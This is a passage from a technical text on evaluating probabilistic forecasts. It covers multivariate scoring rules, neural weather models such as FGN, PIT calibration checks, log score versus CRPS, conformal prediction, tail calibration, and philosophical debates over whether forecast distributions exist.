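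A small error in the one-step coefficient of 0.8 produces an error about $h \times 0.8^{h-1}$ times as large in the $h$-step coefficient. This factor rises to about 2 at four or five steps, then falls to 1.3 at ten and 0.3 at twenty, because the starting value has less effect on more distant values. If the coefficient were 1, the factor would be $h$ and would grow without limit.

Iterating a wrong one-step model can produce much larger errors. Suppose half the variance of demand comes from a slow component that keeps 95% of its deviation from average each day, and half from independent daily noise. Values one day apart then have a correlation of 0.475, and values five days apart 0.387. A forecaster who regresses each day on the last and iterates five times gets a coefficient of $0.475^5 = 0.024$. After a day 40 units above average, that forecast is 1 unit above average, while regressing demand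 directly on its value five days earlier correctly gives 15. The direct method gives a separate distribution for each day, so a forecaster who needs the distribution of a total must also add a copula.

*Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* (Kossaifi, Kovachki and colleagues, 2026) describes another problem with iterating neural networks. The network learns from real weather but must continue from its own simulated weather, which differs slightly from its training data, and the difference can grow with each step. The paper's model stays stable for 60 six-hour steps. But dividing the globe into very small patches made one-step forecasts more accurate and long forecasts unstable, so one-step accuracy is not enough to choose a model for a 15-day forecast.

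### Scoring several values at once

The usual score for a path is the CRPS of each day's forecast, averaged over the days. That average uses $F_1$ and $F_2$ but not the relation between the two days' values, so the independent and correlated two-day forecasts get exactly the same score whatever the outcome. Calibration checks on single days also miss this relation. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2017), in *Verification*, simulated ten-step paths whose neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.72, and compared them with forecasts that had a correlation of 0.51 or 0.82. These forecasts had the right marginals, so a test at any single step would not detect the error.

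One remedy is to score quantities derived from the path, such as totals and maxima. If the true correlation is 0.8 and a forecaster assumes independence, the expected CRPS for the two-day total is 21.8 instead of 21.4, about 2% worse. For the change between the two days, it is 8.8 instead of 7.1, 23% worse. The mistake is easier to detect from the change because the forecaster's standard deviation for it is more than twice the true value.

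The energy score, which Gneiting and Raftery proposed in 2007, extends the CRPS to a whole path by replacing absolute differences with distances:

$$\mathrm{ES}(F,y) = E\,\lVert X-y\rVert - \tfrac12\,E\,\lVert X-X'\rVert,$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are independent paths drawn from the forecast $F$, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of squared components. It is strictly proper, but wrongly assuming independence raises its expected value by only 3% in the two-day example, from 16.9 to 17.4. The average *squared* distance between $X$ and the outcome is a sum over single days and doesn't depend on the correlation at all. Dependence affects the score only because the formula takes the square root before averaging.

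Scheuerer and Hamill proposed the variogram score in 2015 to be more sensitive to dependence:

$$\mathrm{VS}_p(F,y) = \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\Big(|y_i-y_j|^p - E\,|X_i-X_j|^p\Big)^2,$$

with nonnegative weights $w_{ij}$ and usually $p = 0.5$. It compares how far apart each pair of outcomes was with how far apart the forecaster expected them to be. In the two-day example, assuming independence makes the expected score 2.4 times as high. The weakness is that adding 50 units to the forecast for every day leaves all the differences unchanged, so the variogram score cannot detect such an error. It is proper but not strictly proper.

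Researchers disagree about how serious the energy score's weakness is. Pinson and Tastu concluded in 2013 that it discriminates poorly between dependence structures. Ziel and Berk repeated their experiment with pairs of normal variables. When the true correlation was −0.8 and the forecast correlation 0.3, the energy score rose by 5% and the variogram score by about 25%. But a score that rises more may also be noisier, so Ziel and Berk divided the average difference between two forecasts' scores by its standard error. With 512 forecasts and a true correlation of 0, this ratio reached about 4 for the energy score once the forecast correlation was 0.4 or more, but for the variogram score only once it was 0.6. Their own alternative, which multiplies the average CRPS by an energy score for the copula, rose by 12% in the first comparison but gave smaller ratios than the energy score.

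This supports using the energy score for two variables, but forecasts often cover hundreds. Pic, Dombry and colleagues (2024), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation*, cite evidence that the score's insensitivity persists in higher dimensions. Marcotte and colleagues add that a strictly proper score identifies the best forecast only on average, whereas real evaluations use few outcomes. In their tests, five common scoring rules often failed to detect some basic errors. *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules* (2021) and Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen advise using several scores. The energy and variogram scores complement each other because the energy score does respond to errors in the mean.

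### A weather model trained on single values

If averaged CRPS doesn't depend on the joint distribution, you wouldn't expect a model trained only on that score to learn it. Google DeepMind's weather model FGN appears to be an exception. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes the model, which forecasts the global weather 15 days ahead in six-hour steps, each conditional on the previous two states. One step consists of about 87 million numbers.

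To produce one possible future, FGN draws 32 random numbers at each step and feeds them into normalisation layers throughout the network. The same 32 numbers and learned weights apply at every location, so a new draw changes the forecast everywhere together. In training, FGN generates two forecasts for each case, and the loss is the CRPS of each value, averaged over variables and locations, with no term that compares two locations. The last stage of training extends the forecast to as many as eight steps, and the finished system combines four separately trained networks.

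Alet and colleagues compared FGN with GenCast, an earlier DeepMind model that learns the joint distribution of the next state explicitly.

| Quantity scored by CRPS | FGN's average improvement over GenCast |
|---|---|
| Single values | 6.5% |
| Averages over regions 120 to 3,828 km wide | 8.7% |
| Maxima over such regions | 7.5% |
| Wind speed, computed from its two components | 4.8% |
| Difference in geopotential between two pressure levels | 7.8% |

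Better marginals account for some of these gains, but a model without spatial dependence could not have achieved them. If errors at 100 places were independent, they would mostly cancel, and the forecast spread of a regional average would be a tenth of the spread at one place. FGN's tropical cyclone track forecasts also had about a one-day accuracy advantage over GenCast's at lead times of three to five and a half days.

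FGN's gains over GenCast could come from its size, since it uses four networks that are each three times as large as GenCast. Alet and colleagues therefore tested a single network of GenCast's size, with 12-hour steps and no multi-step training. It still beat GenCast on more than 90% of targets and generally did better on the joint measures.

Their explanation, which they call speculation, is that 32 random numbers can't produce unrelated noise at millions of places, so the easiest way to get every marginal right is to learn how the places vary together. Suppose a two-day forecast has one random input $\varepsilon$, which is standard normal, and both days are straight-line functions of it. Correct marginals then require $Y_1 = 100 \pm 20\varepsilon$ and $Y_2 = 100 \pm 20\varepsilon$. The correlation between the days must be 1 or −1, so it can't be 0.8, and the CRPS is the same in both cases.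 Shared noise therefore forces the model to have some dependence, but something else, probably the way the network reuses its weights across locations, has to make that dependence correct.

Scoring single values is enough to learn the joint distribution when the same parameters determine both the marginals and the dependence. In the shop's rule, the coefficient of 0.6 determines both the spread two days ahead and the correlation between the days, so a forecaster who learns it from daily scores also has the joint distribution. *Physics-informed random neural architectures on compact boundaryless multiply connected manifolds* (2026) makes this argument for a restricted class of networks. The argument fails if the true distribution lies outside the class. FGN shows signs of being too restricted, since some of its humidity forecasts contain faint honeycomb patterns that match the network's internal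 mesh. Alet and colleagues suggest that a few more random inputs might remove them.

Other weather modellers differ on whether to rely on the restriction. *STIPP* (2026), a model for the French Alps, uses a small random vector and presents the vector's importance as a hypothesis. *High-Resolution Probabilistic Data-Driven Weather Modeling with a Stretched-Grid* (2025) instead adds a CRPS term on the Fourier coefficients of each weather map. Each coefficient is a weighted sum over all locations, so its distribution depends on how they vary together. For two days, the Fourier coefficients are the total and the difference, the two derived quantities scored above. The extra term is safer for someone who can't test the joint forecasts thoroughly.

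In *Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems* (2026), Greenbury, Jersakova and colleagues compared models trained on CRPS with generative models outside meteorology. They simulated four physical systems on a 64 by 64 grid and gave both kinds of model about 80 million parameters and the same computing budget. The generative model turns noise into a forecast in 50 steps, using a compressed version of the data. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between the stated coverage of the prediction intervals and the share of outcomes inside them.

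| Simulated system | CRPS-trained | Generative |
|---|---|---|
| Advection and diffusion | 4 | 2 |
| Buoyancy-driven flow | 12 | 28 |
| Reaction and diffusion | 20 | 18 |
| Quantum fluid | 4 | 24 |

Calibration usually worsened for both kinds of model as they iterated over 100 steps, and the CRPS-trained models were more consistently the better calibrated. Much of the difference seems to come from the compression, because generative models trained on the uncompressed data had comparable coverage. In some CRPS training runs, coverage deteriorated while the loss was still improving, so Greenbury and colleagues used an interval score to choose which version of each model to keep.

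These results support CRPS training only for marginal forecasts, because Greenbury and colleagues measure coverage one value at a time. Shuffling a set of simulated futures independently at every grid point would not change the coverage or the average CRPS, but it would ruin the forecasts of regional averages on which Alet and colleagues tested FGN.

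## Checking predictive distributions against outcomes

A forecast of $N(524, 16^2)$ for tomorrow's demand is a probability distribution, but we will observe only one outcome. If demand turns out to be 540, that doesn't show whether the forecast was right or wrong, because it gave a 16% chance to demand that high or higher. Any check therefore needs many forecasts and their outcomes. The distribution also changes from day to day, so the shopkeeper can't just compare a histogram of the outcomes with one curve.

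Under Dawid's prequential principle, a check of predictive distributions should use only the distributions the forecaster issued and the outcomes that followed. It should ignore how the forecaster arrived at those distributions and what the forecaster would have issued if events had gone differently. Dawid's abstract *Prequential Analysis* also gives a reason to forecast each observation only from earlier ones. Cross-validation keeps an observation out of its own forecast, but it lets two observations help forecast each other, which can make a method look better than it is.

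### The probability integral transform

The usual way to put different forecasts on a common scale is the probability integral transform (PIT), the value of the predictive CDF at the outcome:

$$p_t = F_t(y_t).$$

For demand of 540 under $N(524,16^2)$, the PIT is 0.84. If the outcome really comes from a continuous distribution $F_t$, then

$$P(F_t(Y) \le u) = P(Y \le F_t^{-1}(u)) = u,$$

so the PIT is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the shape of $F_t$. Over many forecasts, a histogram of the PIT values should be flat. Gneiting and colleagues find 10 or 20 bins generally adequate.

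The shape of a non-flat histogram suggests what is wrong with the forecasts. Suppose the true distribution of demand is $N(524,16^2)$ on each of many similar days, and four forecasters issue different predictive distributions.

| Forecast | PIT values in the lowest tenth | PIT values in the highest tenth | Shape of the histogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10% | 10% | Flat |
| Standard deviation 8, too narrow | 26% | 26% | U |
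| Standard deviation 32, too wide | 0.5% | 0.5% | Hump |
| Mean 532, too high | 22% | 4% | Slopes down |

Using the histogram to check every central interval at once is safer than checking only one. Gneiting and colleagues evaluated 5,136 two-hour-ahead forecasts of wind speed at a wind farm on the border of Oregon and Washington. The 90% intervals from an autoregression contained 90.4% of the outcomes, but its 50% intervals contained 55.6%.

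When forecasts are for one step ahead, successive PIT values should also be independent. (For $k$ steps ahead, ideal forecasts can have PIT values that depend on each other up to $k-1$ steps apart.) The supplier who issues $N(500,20^2)$ for the shop every day has a flat histogram, but high PIT values tend to follow high ones because busy days follow busy days. After conversion to the normal scale, neighbouring PIT values have a correlation of 0.6, so the past contains information the supplier isn't using.

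### Calibration and sharpness

A forecaster whose PIT values are uniform in the long run is probabilistically calibrated. Marginal calibration compares averages instead. For every threshold $y$, the average forecast probability of an outcome at or below $y$ should match the share of outcomes that were:

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T F_t(y) \;\approx\; \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T \mathbf{1}\{y_t \le y\}.$$

Neither property implies the other. Ann's sign-reversed forecasts, for example, were marginally but not probabilistically calibrated.

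Sharpness depends only on the forecasts. Gneiting and colleagues measure it by the width of the prediction intervals, and say forecasters should maximise sharpness subject to calibration. Width and variance suit distributions with one peak but can mislead for others. A forecast that a machine will produce either 0 or 10 items, with equal probability, has a variance of 25. A forecast that gives equal probability to every whole number from 0 to 10 has a variance of only 10, although it excludes none of them. Syrjänen (2025), in *A Measure of Predictive Sharpness for Probabilistic Models*, proposes a measure that ignores where the probability lies and runs from 0 for an even spread to 1 for certainty. The two-value forecast scores 0.9 on this measure.

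### Four forecasters with flat histograms

Gneiting and colleagues ran a simulation to show why calibration checks are not enough. On each of 10,000 occasions they drew a number $\mu$ from $N(0,1)$, which one can think of as the current state of the weather, and then an outcome from $N(\mu,1)$. Four forecasters competed:

- The ideal forecaster knows $\mu$ and issues $N(\mu,1)$.
- The climatological forecaster knows only the long-run distribution and issues $N(0,2)$ every time.
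- The unfocused forecaster knows $\mu$ but issues an equal mixture of $N(\mu,1)$ and $N(\mu+\tau,1)$, where $\tau$ is 1 or −1 at random.
- Hamill's forecaster, named after the meteorologist who devised the example, picks at random from $N(\mu+\tfrac12,1)$, $N(\mu-\tfrac12,1)$ and $N(\mu,1.69)$.

| Forecaster | Outcomes inside 50% interval | Outcomes inside 90% interval | Width of 50% interval | Width of 90% interval | Log score | CRPS |
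|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 51.2% | 90.0% | 1.35 | 3.29 | 1.41 | 0.56 |
| Climatological | 51.3% | 90.7% | 1.91 | 4.65 | 1.75 | 0.78 |
| Unfocused | 50.1% | 90.1% | 1.52 | 3.68 | 1.53 | 0.63 |
| Hamill's | 50.9% | 89.5% | 1.49 | 3.62 | 1.52 | 0.61 |

Coverage doesn't distinguish the four forecasters, and all four PIT histograms are essentially flat. The unfocused forecaster's histogram is flat because its errors on days with upward and downward shifts cancel exactly. For any level $p$, let $\mu + x$ be the forecast's $p$-quantile on a day with an upward shift. On a day with a downward shift, the $p$-quantile is one unit lower, at $\mu + x - 1$. The outcome falls below these quantiles with probabilities $\Phi(x)$ and $\Phi(x-1)$ respectively. Their average is the upward-shifted forecast's CDF at $\mu + x$, which is $p$ by definition.

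Checking marginal calibration reveals both biased forecasters. The outcomes have a variance of 2, but the average of the unfocused forecaster's distributions has a variance of 2.5, and the average for Hamill's forecaster has a variance of 2.4. The check does not flag the climatological forecaster, who is calibrated in both senses but has little information. Comparing the widths of the distributions reveals this weakness, and shows that the ideal forecaster is the sharpest of the four.

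Maximizing sharpness subject to calibration works here, but Gneiting and colleagues offer it as a conjecture. Probabilistic calibration, which a flat histogram indicates, is too weak to support it, because they construct forecasts that are probabilistically calibrated and have a smaller average variance than the ideal ones.

A stronger requirement is auto-calibration, which means that across all occasions with the same predictive distribution, the outcomes follow that distribution. The unfocused forecaster is not auto-calibrated. For example, it issues an equal mixture of $N(0.5,1)$ and $N(1.5,1)$ either when $\mu$ is 0.5 and the shift is upward or when $\mu$ is 1.5 and the shift is downward. The first case is 2.7 times as likely because values of $\mu$ near zero are more common. The forecast has a mean of 1, but the outcomes that follow it average 0.77. A forecaster can look for such errors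 by grouping days by forecast or by regressing outcomes on forecasts.

### The log score and the CRPS

A proper scoring rule combines calibration and sharpness in one penalty. The two most common are the log score and the CRPS:

$$\mathrm{LogS}(F,y) = -\log f(y), \qquad \mathrm{CRPS}(F,y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}\big)^2\,dz,$$

where $f$ is the density of $F$. The CRPS adds up, over all thresholds $z$, the Brier score of the forecast that the outcome will be at most $z$. When the forecast is a sample of simulated values, the equivalent form that engression minimises is more convenient.

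To see why the log score is proper, let the outcome come from $G$ with density $g$. Issuing $f$ instead of $g$ changes the expected penalty by

$$E_G\!\left[-\log\frac{f(Y)}{g(Y)}\right] \;\ge\; E_G\!\left[1 - \frac{f(Y)}{g(Y)}\right] \;\ge\; 0,$$

because $\log x \le x - 1$ and the average of $f/g$ under $G$ is at most 1. The left side is the KL loss of the forecast.

For the CRPS, the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{Y \le z\}$ is a yes-or-no variable with mean $G(z)$. The identity that makes the mean the best forecast under squared error therefore applies at each threshold:

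$$E_G[\mathrm{CRPS}(F,Y)] = \int G(z)\,(1-G(z))\,dz + \int \big(F(z)-G(z)\big)^2\,dz.$$

Only the last integral depends on the forecast, and it is zero when $F = G$.

The log score can penalize large misses more heavily than the CRPS. Under the forecast $N(524,16^2)$, doubling a miss from 56 units to 112 roughly doubles the CRPS, from 47 to 103, but quadruples the part of the log score that depends on the miss, from 6.1 to 24.5. A forecast with zero density at the outcome gets an infinite log score penalty. Gneiting and colleagues therefore describe the CRPS as the more robust rule. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) classes the log score as local, since it depends only on the forecast's density at the outcome. The CRPS also rewards probability placed near the outcome.

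Both rules put the ideal forecaster first, but they can rank imperfect ones differently. Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, compared forecasts whose spread is too large or too small by the same factor. In the shop example, the true variance is 256, and two forecasts with the right mean might have variances of 512 and 128. On the log score, the wide forecast scores 0.10 worse than the true distribution and the narrow one 0.15 worse, so the wide one ranks higher. The expected CRPS is 9.35 for the wide forecast and 9.25 for the narrow one, so the narrow one ranks higher.

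Buchweitz and colleagues prove that the CRPS has this preference in every family of distributions that differ only in scale. The log score has the opposite preference in normal, exponential and most other scale families they examined. This difference affected rankings in the US Covid-19 Forecast Hub, where one team came sixth among the leading forecasters on the log score and second on the CRPS, while another fell from fourth to eighth. Someone who chooses a model by average CRPS should therefore expect slightly overconfident forecasts.

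### Splitting a score into its parts

A score doesn't show whether a forecaster lost points through poor calibration or lack of information. One can split the average score as

$$S = \mathrm{MCB} - \mathrm{DSC} + \mathrm{UNC}.$$

Miscalibration (MCB) is how much recalibrating the forecasts against the outcomes improves their score. Discrimination (DSC) is how much better the recalibrated forecasts score than a constant forecast. Uncertainty (UNC) is the score of the constant forecast, which is the same for every forecaster. Dimitriadis and Puke (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, recalibrate by linear regression and derive tests for whether two forecasters differ in miscalibration or discrimination. Their tests cover means and quantiles, though the decomposition also applies to scores for whole distributions.

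One of their applications concerns the 1% quantile of the daily return on an S&P 500 futures contract from 2008 to 2022. Banks call this quantile the value-at-risk. The HAR model uses price movements within each day, GARCH is a descendant of Engle's ARCH model, and historical simulation takes the 1% quantile of the returns over the last 250 trading days. The score is the pinball loss, and the uncertainty term is 5.579.

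| Model | Score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | p-value of the calibration test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAR | 4.018 | 0.270 | 1.831 | 0.003 |
| GARCH | 4.089 | 0.148 | 1.638 | 0.006 |
| Historical simulation | 5.114 | 0.077 | 0.543 | 0.321 |

The test rejects the calibration of the two best models but not that of the worst, historical simulation. Historical simulation passes because its forecasts are so uninformative, much like those of the climatological forecaster. Dimitriadis and Puke point out that banking rules rely on calibration tests of this kind, so a regulator could reject the most useful forecasts and approve ones that react slowly to a crisis.

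### Training on a proper score

A model trained on a proper score can still be miscalibrated, even though proper scores reward calibration. Lettner, El Ashhab and Schäfer (2026) found this in *Investigating Calibration Challenges in Probabilistic Electricity Price Forecasting*, where they forecast the next 24 hourly electricity prices in European markets from the previous 168. One kind of model turned a neural network's point forecasts into quantiles, and the other, a normalising flow, transformed random noise into prices. In the table, a calibration error of 0 means that the stated and observed coverage agree.

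| Model | Training loss | CRPS | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile model | Pinball loss | 16.87 | 0.107 |
| Quantile model | Loss with a calibration term | 21.74 | 0.273 |
| Normalising flow | Log score | 31.51 | 0.219 |
| Normalising flow | CRPS | 24.87 | 0.145 |
| Normalising flow | Energy score | 25.08 | 0.156 |

The PIT histograms of both kinds of model showed bias or overconfidence. Lettner and colleagues conclude that proper scores often favour sharpness at the expense of reliability, and call for training objectives aimed at calibration. Their results only weakly support such objectives, because the loss with a calibration term gave the worst calibration in the table. They suggest that dependence over time and seasonal shifts may have undermined this loss. The model trained with it also had a different architecture, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the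 loss.

*Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues, 2025) explains why a forecast trained with a proper score can still be miscalibrated. If the family of models contains the true conditional distribution, minimising any strictly proper score finds it, given enough data. If it doesn't, the best-scoring model may be slightly miscalibrated in exchange for being sharper. In one of the paper's simulations, a calibrated forecast had a log score of 1.53 and an uncalibrated one 1.58. The best mixture of the two scored 1.52 and was closer to the truth overall, but it was uncalibrated. A user who needs reliable intervals should therefore still recalibrate the forecasts on later data.

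### Guaranteed coverage

Checks on past forecasts don't guarantee anything about the next one. Conformal prediction is a family of methods that does offer a guarantee, without assuming a model for the data. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe the simplest version, split conformal prediction:

1. Fit any regression method to one part of the data.
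2. Compute the absolute errors of its predictions on the $n$ remaining cases.
3. Find the $\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$-th smallest error, and make the prediction interval extend that far on either side of each new prediction.

Suppose the baker drew the line $100 + 40x$ from older records, without using the eighteen days with zero, one or two cruise ships. For 80% coverage, the baker takes the 16th smallest error from those eighteen days, which is 28 pies. The coverage guarantee requires only exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the cases is equally probable. The next day's error is then equally likely to have any rank among the nineteen errors, so it is among the 16 smallest with probability at least 16/19, or 84%.

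That is marginal coverage, an average over all kinds of day. An interval of 28 pies either way contains all twelve outcomes from days with at most one ship, but only four of the six from days with two. Barber and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose 95% intervals could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they were right often enough for older patients to keep the overall coverage at 95%. Each patient would prefer conditional coverage, a 95% chance that the interval is right given that patient's own covariates.

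Barber and colleagues restate a theorem by Vovk (2012) and by Lei and Wasserman (2014) that rules this out. Suppose a method guarantees coverage of at least $1-\alpha$ given $X = x$ at almost every $x$, for every possible distribution of the data. Then its intervals have infinite expected length at almost every $x$ that has zero probability by itself. This is because, for a covariate such as temperature, no earlier day had exactly tomorrow's value. Demand could behave differently at that value without the records showing it, so only an infinitely long interval can guarantee coverage for every distribution.

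A weaker goal is to guarantee 95% coverage within every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. Barber and colleagues prove that this goal is nearly as hopeless, because no method that achieves it produces shorter intervals on average than raising marginal coverage from 95% to 99.5%. With normal errors, that increase makes the intervals 43% wider.

Forecasters can get around the theorem by weakening the coverage requirement or making stronger assumptions. The number of ships takes three values, each with positive probability, so the baker can apply the method to each separately and get intervals that extend 14, 28 and 42 pies either way. More generally, forecasters can achieve coverage within a limited collection of groups fixed in advance. If the conditional distribution changes smoothly with the covariates, some methods achieve conditional coverage as the data grow. *Conditional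 predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) cites further compromises, including one that assumes a mixture distribution for the errors. Any claim to have estimated a conditional distribution therefore depends partly on assumptions about how similar cases relate, and checking cannot remove the need for them.

Conformal predictive systems extend conformal prediction from intervals to distributions. Allen, Pescara and Ziegel (2026), in *Residual distribution predictive systems*, explain that these systems produce a band between two CDFs. If the data are exchangeable, the band is guaranteed to contain a probabilistically calibrated predictive distribution, though the forecaster doesn't know which one it is. On a day with one ship, the baker's errors give demand of at most 150 pies a probability between 13/19 and 14/19, or 68% to 74%. The band's thickness, 1/19, shrinks as the records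 grow. With eighteen errors, the upper end of the band remains open, and a 99% conformal interval would be infinitely long. The paper's version works with any regression method, though its bands can be very thick for some regressions. The original full version, which doesn't split the data, restricts the choice of regression method.

All these proofs assume exchangeability, which time series violate because their order matters. Suppose a shop's forecast errors have a standard deviation of 10 in calm spells and 30 in erratic ones. A 90% interval set during a calm spell extends 16 units either way and contains only 42% of outcomes in the next erratic spell. An interval set using equal stretches of both extends about 38 units either way. It contains nearly every outcome in calm spells and 80% in erratic ones, so the misses cluster when they are likely to do the most harm. A common fix is to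 widen the interval after each miss and narrow it after each hit. This keeps the long-run miss rate near its target, but the chance of a miss on a particular day can still be far from that target.

### Rare and extreme outcomes

People often judge forecasters only after a disaster. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn of the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. An appeals court later acquitted the scientists, and the Supreme Court upheld their acquittal in 2015. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that scoring forecasts only on extreme outcomes can rank a bad forecaster above a perfect one. The paper's simulation draws outcomes from $N(\mu,\tfrac23)$, with $\mu$ drawn from $N(0,\tfrac13)$. The perfect forecaster knows $\mu$, the unconditional forecaster issues $N(0,1)$, and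 the extremist always adds 2.5 to the perfect forecaster's mean.

| Forecaster | CRPS, all outcomes | CRPS, largest 5% of outcomes only | Threshold-weighted CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist scores best when forecasts are judged only on the largest outcomes. Multiplying a proper score by a weight $w(y)$ that depends on the outcome makes it improper, because a forecaster then does best by issuing a density proportional to $w(y)\,g(y)$ instead of the true density $g(y)$. If only outcomes above a threshold count, the forecaster does best by putting all the probability above it. The problem is worst when outcomes are hard to predict. If $\mu$ explains enough of the variation in outcomes, the perfect forecaster scores best even on the largest ones.

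Grouping cases by forecast instead of by outcome causes no such trouble. One can also keep every case and weight the thresholds inside the CRPS:

$$\mathrm{twCRPS}(F,y) = \int w(z)\,\big(F(z)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le z\}\big)^2\,dz.$$

This remains proper, because the Brier score at each threshold is proper and the weights don't depend on the outcome. The last column of the table uses it with weight only on thresholds above 1.64, and the perfect forecaster again ranks first. Weighting doesn't necessarily make the better of two forecasts easier to detect. In one of the simulations by Lerch and colleagues, tests that used the ordinary log score were about as powerful as tests that used weighted scores, or more powerful.

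Even weighted scores can miss errors in the far tail. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, cite a proof by Brehmer and Strokorb that no proper scoring rule can reliably distinguish the true distribution from one with the wrong tail. A forecast that differs from the true distribution only beyond a very high threshold can have a completely wrong tail and still have an expected score arbitrarily close to that of the true distribution.

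Allen and colleagues therefore check the tail directly, for outcomes above a high threshold $t$. One check is whether exceedances happen as often as forecast:

$$\frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}\{y_i > t\}}{\sum_i \big(1 - F_i(t)\big)} \approx 1.$$

One check of the upper tail compares the number of outcomes above a threshold $t$ with the number the forecasts imply. If a year's forecasts imply 10 days with demand above $t$ and 16 occur, the ratio is 1.6 and the forecasts understate the risk. The other checks how far the outcomes exceed the threshold. For each outcome $y_i$ above $t$, with forecast distribution $F_i$, the PIT of the forecast's tail is $(F_i(y_i)-F_i(t))/(1-F_i(t))$, and these values should be uniform. Forecasts can pass either check and fail the other. Auto-calibration implies tail calibration, but a flat PIT histogram does not. A higher threshold represents the tail better but leaves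 fewer cases.

Wessel and colleagues tested forecasts of wind speed three days ahead at 124 British weather stations. They treated speeds above 12.5 metres per second, about 2.5% of the training observations, as the tail. They trained a simple parametric model and two kinds of neural network on the CRPS, and none was reliably calibrated in the tail, even when its overall calibration looked good. When they trained each kind of network 100 times on the same data, the CRPS and overall calibration stayed nearly the same, but tail calibration varied widely because of randomness in training alone.

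Adding a penalty for tail miscalibration to the parametric model's training loss reduced that miscalibration by 65% on new data, but it made the CRPS 4.8% worse and nearly tripled the overall miscalibration, which had been small. Adding a threshold-weighted CRPS instead reduced tail miscalibration by 45% and made the ordinary CRPS only 0.1% worse, so it better suits a user who cares about both storms and ordinary days.

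## Whether there is a distribution to estimate

The shop's rule defined a distribution for tomorrow's demand, and simulations that test calibration draw their outcomes from distributions someone chose. But next year's inflation will take only one value, and nobody will see the others it might have taken. Forecasters who issue a distribution for it disagree about what that distribution is, and some economists doubt that it means anything.

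### Chances, beliefs and Knight's uncertainty

On one view, the distribution is a property of the process that produces the outcome, whether or not anybody knows it. A radium atom has a 50% chance of decaying within about 1,600 years, and physicists know of nothing about the atom that would change the figure. Gneiting and colleagues set up their theory in similar terms, with a "nature" that always has at least as much information as the forecaster. Demand at a shop fits this view less well. Somebody who knew every customer's plans could forecast it almost exactly, so the spread of 16 units reflects what the shopkeeper doesn't know. Saying that the process has a distribution then assumes a stable mechanism that would produce outcomes in fixed proportions if the same known circumstances kept recurring.

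The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti rejected that assumption. In the preface to *Theory of Probability* (1974) he declared, in capitals, that probability does not exist. He treated probability as a person's degree of belief, measured by the price at which the person would buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens. He required only that these prices be coherent, meaning that they don't guarantee a loss. A shopkeeper who gives a 60% chance to demand above 500 and a 50% chance to demand of 500 or less would pay 1.10 for the two tickets, exactly one of which will pay 1. The Brier score, on which lower is better, penalises the same mistake. The shopkeeper's two probabilities together score 0.41 if demand exceeds 500 and 0.61 if it doesn't, while 55% and 45% would score 0.405 and 0.605.

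De Finetti also explained why talk of unknown probabilities is so useful. Suppose an inspector records whether each item from a machine is defective, and thinks the order of the results carries no information. If that holds for records of every length, the probability the inspector gives to any particular record with $k$ defects in $n$ items must have the form

$$\int_0^1 \theta^k (1-\theta)^{n-k}\, d\mu(\theta).$$

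Somebody who thought that every item had the same unknown chance $\theta$ of being defective, and had a prior $\mu$ for it, would believe this. The inspector can calculate with $\theta$ without supposing that it exists, and the posterior predictive distribution is then the forecast itself, not an approximation to a truer one. With a uniform prior on $\theta$ between 0 and 1, for example, three defects in 50 items give the next item a 4/52 chance of being defective, or 7.7%.

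Coherence is a weak requirement, though. Even a shopkeeper who is certain that demand will be seven units tomorrow meets it. Philip Dawid found another difficulty in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982). He proved that a coherent forecaster who learns each outcome before the next forecast must be certain of being calibrated in the long run, and so cannot allow for the possibility that the whole model is wrong.

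A future value may have no distribution to estimate, a possibility central to the economist Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). Knight used "risk" for cases where the odds can be worked out, by calculation or from many similar cases, and "uncertainty" for situations too unusual to group with others. An insurer can estimate the odds of a fire from records of thousands of houses, but someone launching a new kind of product has no comparable records. John Kay and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, revived the argument in *Radical Uncertainty* (2020). They cite the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, who in August 2007 reported price moves of 25 standard deviations on several days in a row. Under a normal distribution, one such day has a probability below 1 in $10^{137}$. The model was wrong, and the probabilities calculated from it did not account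 for that. Kay and King recommend asking what is going on and looking for plans that survive surprises, rather than inventing probabilities.

Knight's complaint is that other people have no reason to rely on a forecaster's probability. A follower of de Finetti can answer that anyone who acts is betting on something, and so has a probability whether or not they write it down. That seems right, but it only supports the forecaster's entitlement to a probability.

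### One event, many classes

An event belongs to many classes with different frequencies, so past frequencies alone don't settle which probability to rely on. Suppose a shop has records for 400 days, and demand exceeded 520 on 120 of them. If tomorrow will be rainy and there will be a market nearby, it also belongs to the classes of rainy days and market days, in which demand may have exceeded 520 more or less often.

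| Class of days | Days | Demand above 520 |
|---|---|---|
| All days | 400 | 30% |
| Rainy days | 40 | 25% |
| Market days | 40 | 60% |
| Rainy market days | 3 | 33% |

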